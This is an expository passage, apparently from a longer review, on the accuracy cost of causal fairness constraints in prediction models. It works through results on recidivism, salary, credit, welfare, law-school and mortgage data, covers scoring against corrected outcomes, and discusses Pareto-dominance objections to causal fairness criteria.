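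An earlier experiment by Nabi and Shpitser also blocked only the direct effect of race. Without a constraint, being African-American rather than Caucasian multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3, close to the factor of 1.34 implied by Edström and colleagues' shift of 0.29. Nabi and Shpitser limited this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 by rejecting every draw of a Bayesian tree model that violated the limits. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, and to 64.0% when they dropped race from the model.

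The constrained model could keep using race as long as the average effect stayed within the limits, so it makes sense that it lost less accuracy than the model without race. The 3.8-point loss from dropping race is harder to reconcile with the negligible direct effect in Plečko and Bareinboim. But Nabi and Shpitser give single test-set figures, so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Salaries, credit and welfare

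In their main example, Plečko and Bareinboim predicted the logarithm of salary from 2018 census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Blocking the direct, indirect or spurious effect raised the root mean squared error. Blocking the indirect effect, which runs through education, family status and work, raised it the most. Blocking either the direct or the indirect effect substantially narrowed the pay gap in the predictions. The agency in the example blocks only the direct effect, which had the best causal fairness/utility ratio.

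The third dataset contains records of credit-card clients, some of whom defaulted on a payment. Sex was again the protected attribute, age the background factor, and marital status, education, employment and financial history the mediators. Across ten bootstrap samples, the direct and spurious effects were so close to zero that blocking them did not detectably change AUC. Blocking the indirect effect lowered AUC by 5 points and narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted risk by only 1.5 points. In the example, the bank decides that financial history is a legitimate basis for lending and leaves its model unconstrained.

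Blocking the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most in all three datasets. This is expected from the two-path example whenever the mediator varies much more among individuals within a group than between the groups. Financial history strongly predicts default but differs only slightly between men and women, so a predictor that cannot use it loses far more accuracy than the gap it removes would suggest.

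The same pattern appears in a much larger set of administrative records. Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, studied 94,274 people in the Netherlands who had received social welfare or had to repay welfare they were not entitled to. They balanced the sample so that half the people had received a repayment claim, and the models predicted who had. The protected attribute was Western or non-Western background.

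Helwegen and colleagues sorted the other inputs into three kinds. Base variables do not depend on ethnicity, resolving variables may legitimately pass on its influence, and the remaining covariates may not. They also trained a neural network to infer a hidden background factor for each person that was meant to be independent of ethnicity. The table shows averages over 20 random splits, each with 9,000 test records. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of people the model flagged.

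| Inputs | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including ethnicity | 0.668 | 5.1 |
| Everything except ethnicity | 0.668 | 3.6 |
| Hidden factor, base variables, corrected resolving variables | 0.584 | 2.2 |
| Hidden factor and base variables | 0.586 | 2.3 |
| Hidden factor only | 0.547 | 1.9 |

Dropping ethnicity did not reduce accuracy. Also blocking its influence through the ordinary covariates lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, half of the model's lead over a coin toss, and narrowed the gap by only another 1.4 points. Allowing influence through the resolving variables did not restore any accuracy. Ordinary models without constraints reached accuracies of 0.683 to 0.691, so the method lost some accuracy even before it blocked any influence.

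Age mattered for the classification here too. Helwegen and colleagues first treated it as a base variable, which every fair model could have used. They moved it to the covariates because age and ethnicity were related in the data, so the fair models lost access to its recorded value. They don't report how much of the 8 points this change accounts for.

Their accuracy figures also depend on what the authorities recorded. Everyone without a repayment claim counts as a lawful recipient, including people whose unlawful claims nobody had discovered. All the losses in this section are losses of accuracy in predicting such records.

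### Law-school grades and older benchmarks

The first measurements came from a survey of students at 163 US law schools. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from race, sex, undergraduate grades and the score on the law-school admission test (LSAT). They compared four predictors:

| Predictor | Root mean squared error | Squared error above the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.873 | 0 |
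| Without race and sex | 0.894 | 0.037 |
| Counterfactually fair, from residuals of grades and test scores | 0.918 | 0.081 |
| Counterfactually fair, from an inferred "knowledge" variable | 0.929 | 0.101 |

The second model is still unfair, for the same reason as in the salary example. The two fair models raise the root mean squared error by 5% and 6%, and they differ because they make different causal assumptions. The more accurate one assumes that race and sex shift grades and scores by a fixed amount, so it can use what is left of each after subtracting that amount. The other makes weaker assumptions and has less information to predict with.

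These percentages depend on noise, as in the simulations, but nobody can observe the noise variance in real grades. The full model's squared error of 0.76 is only an estimated upper limit on that variance, because missing inputs or a poor model may account for some of the error. The extra error of 0.081 could therefore be a small or a large share of what a perfect model could have predicted from these inputs.

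Generali Lince and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2026, comparing only Black and White students and treating race as the only protected attribute. They inferred each student's ability using the weaker of Kusner and colleagues' two sets of assumptions. A model trained on this ability alone had a root mean squared error of 1.086. Their own method, which also uses the student's rank among students of the same race and ability, had an error of 1.054 and an unfairness of 0.009. A competing method had almost the same error, 1.052, but ten times the unfairness.

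Their method's lower error is consistent with their simulation, in which a model trained on ability alone was also the less accurate of the two. The model based on inferred knowledge had an error of 0.929 in Kusner and colleagues' test and 1.086 in this one, so errors from the two studies are not comparable, even though both used the same survey.

On the Adult income data, Chiappa and Gillam found that correcting the mediators kept more accuracy than averaging over them, until late in training. With a correction for women only, accuracy stayed above 80% until step 15,000 and fell to 76% at step 20,000. The uncorrected predictions had also become about 2 points worse by step 20,000, so the correction does not explain all of the late fall. The averaging method's accuracy was 72%, below the dummy classifier's 74%.

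Chiappa and Gillam also ran tests on two smaller datasets. In German records of 1,000 loan applicants, they blocked the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, housing and the status of the applicant's checking account. The correction lowered accuracy by 0 to 1 point. But the test set had only 300 applicants, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.5 points, and a loss of 1 point means three more applicants were misclassified.

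The other dataset, the records of 4,526 applicants to Berkeley, was altered so that admissions directly favoured men, which allows a check against a known answer. A model that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate, so the blocked path accounted for 3.7 points of accuracy. The paper's method reached 67.1%, so most of its loss came from the constraint and at most about a point came from the method's own errors.

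*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) compares several methods on the Adult and German data. The paper's method, which limits the unfair effect on each person, was less accurate than one that limits only the average unfair effect, as expected from the theory for flexible models. The paper's method was about as accurate as Chiappa and Gillam's correction and more accurate than a baseline that removes features.

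### Results under other causal diagrams

The causal diagram doesn't change a predictor's measured error, but it determines which effects the predictor has removed. For the law-school data, *FairPFN* (2025) adds two arrows to the diagram of Kusner and colleagues, one from undergraduate grades to the LSAT and one from the LSAT to first-year grades. Race and sex then have an indirect effect on first-year grades as well as a direct one. A law school that regards the LSAT as a legitimate criterion could permit that indirect effect under the *FairPFN* diagram, but not under the original, where the LSAT does not cause first-year grades.

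Hidden common causes raise the same difficulty without visibly changing the data. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) takes a predictor that is exactly fair if nothing unmeasured links undergraduate grades and LSAT scores. It then calculates the worst violation of fairness that could occur if a hidden factor correlated the two with a given strength. The predictor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the same loss of accuracy may bring full fairness or only part of it.

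Researchers also disagree about whether race directly affects the COMPAS score. Nabi and Shpitser approximated the score with a model that did not use race and still estimated a large direct effect, an odds ratio of 2.1 between African-American and Caucasian defendants. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead traces the racial bias in the score to a spurious path. A constraint on the direct path would change the score considerably if the first analysis is right, but if race has no direct effect, it would leave the score, its accuracy and the disparity unchanged.

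### Why some studies find almost no loss

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reported that improving fairness caused practically no loss of accuracy in four public programmes. One model helped a county in Kansas choose 500 former jail inmates for mental-health outreach. Another ranked apartment buildings in San José, California, for safety inspections. A third identified 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and a fourth identified 1,000 school projects likely to go unfunded on a crowdfunding site.

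Each programme could help only a fixed number of cases, so Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted need. They defined fairness as equal recall, meaning the programme reaches the same share of cases in need in every group. Without fairness constraints, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others in the outreach programme, and the disparity in the student data reached 250%.

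To equalise recall, the study gave each group its own score threshold and kept the total number of selected cases the same. The thresholds were set on data from one period and tested on data from a later one. In an initial test of many models for the outreach programme, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. In each of the four programmes, the average change was at most 1 point, and no difference was statistically significant.

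Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the loss of accuracy depends on the constraint, and that studies finding no trade-off often use criteria a perfect predictor satisfies, such as equal recall. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would identify everyone in need in every group, so equalising recall would not reduce its accuracy. But the model would also reproduce the full influence of race or sex on the outcome, and a constraint that blocks this influence would make it less accurate.

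Rodolfa and colleagues' method also leaves the model unchanged. It keeps every input, including the mediators, and explicitly uses group membership to set the thresholds. Only people near the cut-off are added to or dropped from the list. Suppose a programme selects 500 people and has to replace 50 of them to equalise recall. If 45% of the people dropped are in need, compared with 40% of those who replace them, precision falls by 50 × 0.05/500, or half a percentage point. In contrast, blocking the path through prior offences changes the prediction for nearly every defendant.

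Rodolfa and colleagues suggest similar reasons for their result. They expect larger losses when a programme has room for many more cases, because the threshold then lies among lower scores and equal recall may require a larger shift. They also expect larger losses when a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

Results on COMPAS suggest that non-causal criteria can also reduce accuracy substantially. *CAFP* (2026) tests equalised odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. This constraint lowered accuracy to about 62% for every type of model tested, about the same as Edström and colleagues' least accurate constrained predictor. The paper's own method, which averages a model's predictions over counterfactual versions of each record, lost very little accuracy and still improved the group measures of fairness. Equalised odds would not reduce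 the accuracy of a perfect predictor, but these models are far from perfect because reoffending is hard to predict.

Causal constraints do not always reduce accuracy much. In Plečko and Bareinboim's experiments, the loss was negligible for the direct effect of race on reoffending and for the direct and spurious effects of sex on credit default, although they conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. The Dutch models lost no accuracy when they stopped using ethnicity. In each case, the blocked path carried little information that the model could not get elsewhere.

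## When the lost accuracy is not a loss

Every accuracy loss reported so far comes from comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. If an employer pays women $2,000 less than equally experienced men, the salary records contain that gap, and a predictor that leaves it out must get some recorded salaries wrong. Edström and colleagues therefore call the loss of predictive performance "expected and even desirable" when the aim is to avoid a bias in the process that generated the data. They refer to the variable their simulated networks predict as the unfair outcome. On this view, the unconstrained predictor is more accurate only at predicting outcomes that include the bias.

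### Scoring against a corrected outcome

In the four-variable example, the constraint blocks the direct influence of X on Y = −X + Z + W + noise. Suppose this influence is a bias, and that without it the outcome would have been

Y* = Z + W + noise

The unconstrained predictor, −X + Z + W, differs from the expected value of the corrected outcome Y* by X, so its excess loss is Var X = 2.0. The re-fitted predictor, 0.8Z + 0.4W, differs from it by 0.2Z + 0.6W, the best guess of X from Z and W, so its excess loss is the variance of that guess, 1.4. The effect-preserving predictor, Z + W, equals the expected value of Y*, so its excess loss is 0. On the recorded outcome, the excess losses of the three predictors are 0, 0.6 and 2.0, so their ranking is reversed.

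The re-fitted predictor's error is 0.6 higher than the unconstrained predictor's on the recorded outcome and 0.6 lower on the corrected one. The two differences are the same size because the unconstrained predictor's error against Y* has two uncorrelated parts. One is the part of X that Z and W cannot explain (variance 0.6), which the re-fitted predictor leaves out. The other is the guess of X from Z and W (variance 1.4), which adds to both predictors' error. The same split works for any corrected outcome that depends only on the permitted inputs and noise.

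The same happens with counterfactual fairness in the salary example. The best fair predictor, W − 2X + 2, has an excess loss of 4 on the recorded salaries. Suppose the right salary for everyone is what they would have earned as a man, which is W − 2X + 4 on average. The fair predictor is then $2,000 too low for everybody, so its excess loss is 4. The unconstrained predictor is right for men and $4,000 too low for women, so its excess loss is 8. The fair predictor's loss is now 4 lower than the unconstrained predictor's, whereas on the records it was 4 higher. It still gets the level of pay wrong, because the constraint does not determine whether women's pay should rise or men's should fall.

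These gains assume that the whole direct effect is a bias. Suppose instead that only a share s of it is, so that the corrected outcome is −(1 − s)X + Z + W + noise. In the four-variable example, the excess losses are then

unconstrained: 2s²

re-fitted: 0.6(1 − s)² + 1.4s²

effect-preserving: 2(1 − s)²

All three equal 0.5 at s = 1/2. The unconstrained predictor is the most accurate when s is below 1/2, and the effect-preserving predictor is the most accurate when s is above it. The re-fitted predictor is never the best. A developer who believes that a quarter of the gap is bias would do better removing a quarter of the direct effect than using any of the three.

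### The correction depends on the causal judgement

The corrected outcome also depends on which path people regard as unfair. In the four-variable example, X lowers Y by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through W, so its total causal effect is zero. The table lists the excess losses for each judgement about which paths are unfair.

| Influence of X judged unfair | Expected corrected outcome | Unconstrained | Re-fitted | Effect-preserving |
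|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −X + Z + W | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Direct | Z + W | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Through W | −2X + Z + W | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Both | −X + Z + W | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

If both paths are unfair, the correction changes nothing, because the two influences cancel. Blocking only the direct path then makes predictions less accurate on both the recorded and the corrected outcome. If only the path through W is unfair, predictions made with the direct path blocked are four times as far from the corrected outcome as predictions made with no constraint.

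Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar cancellation to criticise counterfactual fairness. In their example, workers of one gender perform better, but the employer pays the other gender a premium that exactly offsets this, so average pay is equal. The salaries pass a test of counterfactual fairness although the employer discriminates. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness restricts a predictor and was never a test of recorded outcomes. The outcome that the predictor is trained on may well be biased.

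Nobody observes the corrected outcome, so no test set can show which row of the table applies. The records may even mislead a developer about whether a model treats groups equally. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this a "biased ruler effect". It tested models that outlined objects in images and scored them on their overlap with reference outlines, some of them deliberately corrupted. On a set of face photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% narrowed the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against the clean outlines widened from 5.5% to 17.0%.

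### When the fair predictor is the most accurate one

The idea that a constraint can improve accuracy on unbiased data began outside causal research. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated fair labels for a test set and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Blum and Stangl (2020) showed that fairness constraints can help a model recover from biased training data. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites other work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

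Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give conditions under which this must happen for counterfactual fairness. They compare a biased training population with an unbiased target population. Their theorem concerns the counterfactually fair predictor with the smallest loss on the training population. It states that this predictor also has the smallest loss of all predictors on the target population if the attribute and the outcome are associated only because of how people entered the data, in one of two ways:

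- Entry depends on the attribute and the outcome, and the overall distribution of the outcome is the same in both populations.
- Entry depends on the attribute and the inputs.

The loss must reward correct probabilities, as squared error and cross-entropy do. The attribute must share no causes with the other variables. The association must be "purely spurious", meaning that, among people with the same attribute, only inputs that the attribute does not influence help to predict the outcome.

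The proof starts from the earlier result that the best fair predictor is the average outcome given U, here the inputs that the attribute does not influence. In the target population, the attribute carries no information about the outcome, so the best predictor of any kind is also the average outcome given U. The remaining step is to show that this average is the same in both populations. If entry depends on the inputs, the averages are equal because selecting by inputs does not change the distribution of outcomes among people with the same inputs. If entry depends on the outcome, selection does not change the distribution of U among people with the same outcome, so by Bayes' theorem the averages are equal as long as the overall outcome rates match.

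A medical example illustrates the first condition. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each group is ill, and a test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Clinics record 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in group 1, but 20% of the ill and 80% of the healthy in group 2. In the records, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 are ill. For someone who tests positive, a model that uses group membership predicts a 94% chance of illness in group 1 and a 50% chance in group 2. The fair model predicts 80% for both groups, which is the correct figure for the whole population.

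On the clinics' records, the fair model's excess squared error is 0.042. In the whole population, its excess squared error is zero, while the unconstrained model's is 0.055. The fair model's zero error depends on the records having the same overall illness rate as the population. If 80% of all the recorded people were ill, the fair model would predict a 94% chance of illness after any positive test, which is too high.

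The theorem does not cover outcomes recorded wrongly. Anthis and Veitch explain that no simple condition exists for this case, because the result depends on how the wrong records arise from the true outcomes. Suppose two equally large groups reoffend at the same rates, but the police detect 80% of offences in the first group and 40% in the second. For people with a true risk of 50%, the unconstrained model predicts 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, while the fair model predicts 30% in both. The fair model ranks people correctly and is closer to the truth on average, but all its predictions are too low.

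The theorem also does not cover the salary example, where sex influences pay through the employer's behaviour and experience, not through how the data were collected. It therefore excludes biased policing and unequal pay, the cases people most often cite to justify the lost accuracy.

Anthis and Veitch tested all three kinds of bias on the Adult income records. They gave half of the people an invented protected attribute that influenced one input, the recorded race, and then added each bias artificially. The fair predictor averages the unconstrained model's outputs for both values of the attribute, weighted by group size. Figures are accuracies in percent.

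| Bias added | Biased data, unconstrained | Biased data, fair | Unbiased data, unconstrained | Unbiased data, fair | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recorded outcomes | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Selection by outcome | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Selection by inputs | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.8 |

With selection by outcome, the constraint lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on the biased data but raises it by 1 point on the unbiased data, where the fair predictor does as well as a model trained without the bias. With wrong records, the constraint also raises accuracy on the unbiased data, but the fair predictor stays almost 5 points below a model trained without the bias. With selection by inputs, the constraint changes nothing, because the attribute adds no information once the model has the inputs.

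### Testing in a corrected world

When no unbiased data exist, researchers can try to construct them. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) use the idea of a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. In that world, the groups have equal outcome rates, so fairness criteria that usually conflict, such as equal error rates and predictive parity, can hold at the same time.

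They first simulated loan applications in 25 pairs of datasets, each with one dataset from a biased world and one from the corrected world. They trained boosted-tree models on the biased data with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions, using 11 penalty strengths that ranged from zero to enough to remove almost all of the gap. As the penalty grew, the models' AUC fell on biased test data but rose on test data from the corrected world.

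Two methods then converted the biased test data into an approximation of the corrected data. Both replace the values of protected group members with the values at the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, a woman's debt at the 70th percentile for women becomes the 70th percentile debt for men. On the converted data, AUC again rose with the penalty.

Leininger and colleagues repeated the test on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, for which no corrected world is available. Lenders approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. As the penalty increased, the AUC fell slightly on the recorded approvals and rose slightly on the converted ones. Models trained and tested on converted data had an AUC of 0.712 or 0.713, compared with 0.716 for the recorded data. The gap between the groups' predicted approval rates fell from 19 percentage points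 to about 1.

The mortgage results are weaker evidence than the simulation. The conversion removes the relation between race and approval from the test data, so predictions that do not differ by race on average should fit that data better. Leininger and colleagues use the rising curve to check that the conversion worked, but the curve cannot show that the converted approvals are the ones an unbiased lender would have made. They acknowledge that the method depends on a correct causal diagram and that they treated every path from race to approval as unjust. They also treated gender as a background factor, although it could itself be a protected attribute.

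### When the recorded difference is real

Whether accuracy should be measured against the corrected outcome depends on what the records represent. An arrest record is an imperfect measurement of whether somebody committed a crime, so the corrected version is an estimate of a fact. A salary or a mortgage approval is a past decision, and reproducing it accurately has little value to an agency or lender that wants to decide differently. Silva warns against training on past decisions because nobody knows which refusals were mistakes, and would rather predict performance and then set salaries by an open rule.

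A lender or insurer bears the cost of a loan default or insurance claim whatever caused it. In the smoking example, the averaged price covers 0.200 claims for a woman who smokes, but she still makes 0.241 on average. The corrected outcome describes what would happen in a different society, so a predictor that is accurate for that society gets the costs wrong in this one.

Silva considers a business owner whose ethnic background exposes the business to prejudice. A counterfactually fair predictor averages over what would happen to the owner with and without that background, but the actual owner still faces the prejudice. An owner who receives a loan and defaults on it is left in debt. A student whom a fair predictor helps into a demanding programme may face the same obstacles there as before and fail to graduate.

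Silva answers that a higher risk is not a certainty, and that institutions can change who bears it. Lenders could use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining applicants with the fair one. Governments or charities could cover part of the losses, and universities could make it easy for struggling students to transfer. These measures do not make the fair predictor more accurate about defaults, but they cover its errors openly instead of leaving the applicant or the bank to bear them. Somebody still has to calculate how large those errors are, and the relevant figure is the excess loss on the recorded outcome.

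Another criticism is that counterfactual fairness does too little for people who succeed against the odds. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) describe a law-school applicant with a severe disability whose grades match those of an average applicant. They argue that a fair predictor would treat this exceptional person as average. Silva shows that it would not. Suppose the disability lowers any applicant's score by 20 points, and two applicants both score 60, one with the disability and one without. The applicant with the disability would have scored 80 without it, and the other would have scored 40 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's two scores gives the applicant with the disability 70 and the other 50.

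### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more general objection, about decisions instead of predictions. They imagine a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. Everyone with a say in admissions values an applicant by their chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. People may disagree about the size of λ, but they agree on the ranking within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer another policy that stays within the admissions limit.

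"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that the only undominated policies set a threshold for each group and admit everybody above it. It also proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of several causal fairness criteria is strongly dominated. The criteria include counterfactual and path-specific fairness. "Almost every" means that a small random change to the distribution would remove any exception.

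The argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalised odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. If each group has its own threshold, the condition on future graduates links the thresholds, and the number of places then determines them. This leaves only one policy, which can meet the condition on future non-graduates only by coincidence. A slight change in the distribution of non-graduates makes it fail.

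In their simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, both counterfactual fairness and the path-specific version force the college to admit by lottery. A smaller example shows how much worse a lottery can be. Suppose 500 applicants from each of two groups compete for 200 places. Chances of graduating are spread evenly from 40% to 100% in the first group and from 20% to 80% in the second, which is underrepresented. A lottery admits about 100 from each group, of whom about 120 graduate. If the college instead takes the top 90 from the first group and the top 110 from the second, about 166 graduate and the class has more students from the underrepresented group, so anyone with λ ≥ 0 prefers this policy to the lottery.

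In another surprising result, path-specific fairness lets the college use only age if it also knows the applicants' ages and race has no influence on age. Nilforoshan and colleagues propose dropping the constraint and putting the preference for diversity into the objective. They acknowledge that this still requires estimating the effects of each decision and finding out what people prefer.

### The premises and the replies

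The dominance result assumes that people care only about who gets in, how likely those students are to graduate and which group they belong to. Somebody who objects to a decision because race influenced it, whatever the consequences, may not favour the alternative policy. The undominated policies also generally use a different threshold for each racial group, so a law that forbids such thresholds would rule out many of them.

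For path-specific and counterfactual fairness, the theorem also assumes that an applicant's value to the college and the value the same applicant would have had in another group do not determine each other. The two-path example again falls outside the result because it shifts experience by a constant. If race shifted every test score by the same amount, thresholds that differed by that amount would be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such exact shifts unrealistic, because race probably affects scores in complex ways that differ between people.

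Silva offers a different defence, which separates predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information a predictor may take from the inputs, but it does not set the loss function or determine what the user does with the predictions. A developer can build the most accurate predictor that the permitted information allows, and a college can then add other requirements, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion alone to deliver Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it".

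How well this defence works depends on how much information the constraint leaves. In the salary example, the fair predictor W − 2X + 2 ranks applicants within each sex in the same order as the unconstrained predictor 2X + W. An employer who wants the most productive staff could rank applicants by the fair predictor and choose how many women and men to hire. With the right numbers, this reproduces any policy that sets a separate threshold for each sex, including all the undominated ones. The decisions would generally not be counterfactually fair, because the employer sets the numbers separately for each sex. In the test-score example with a correlation of 0.99, exact fairness allows only a constant prediction, so the college cannot use it to rank applicants, and no later rule for using the predictions can recover the information the constraint removed.
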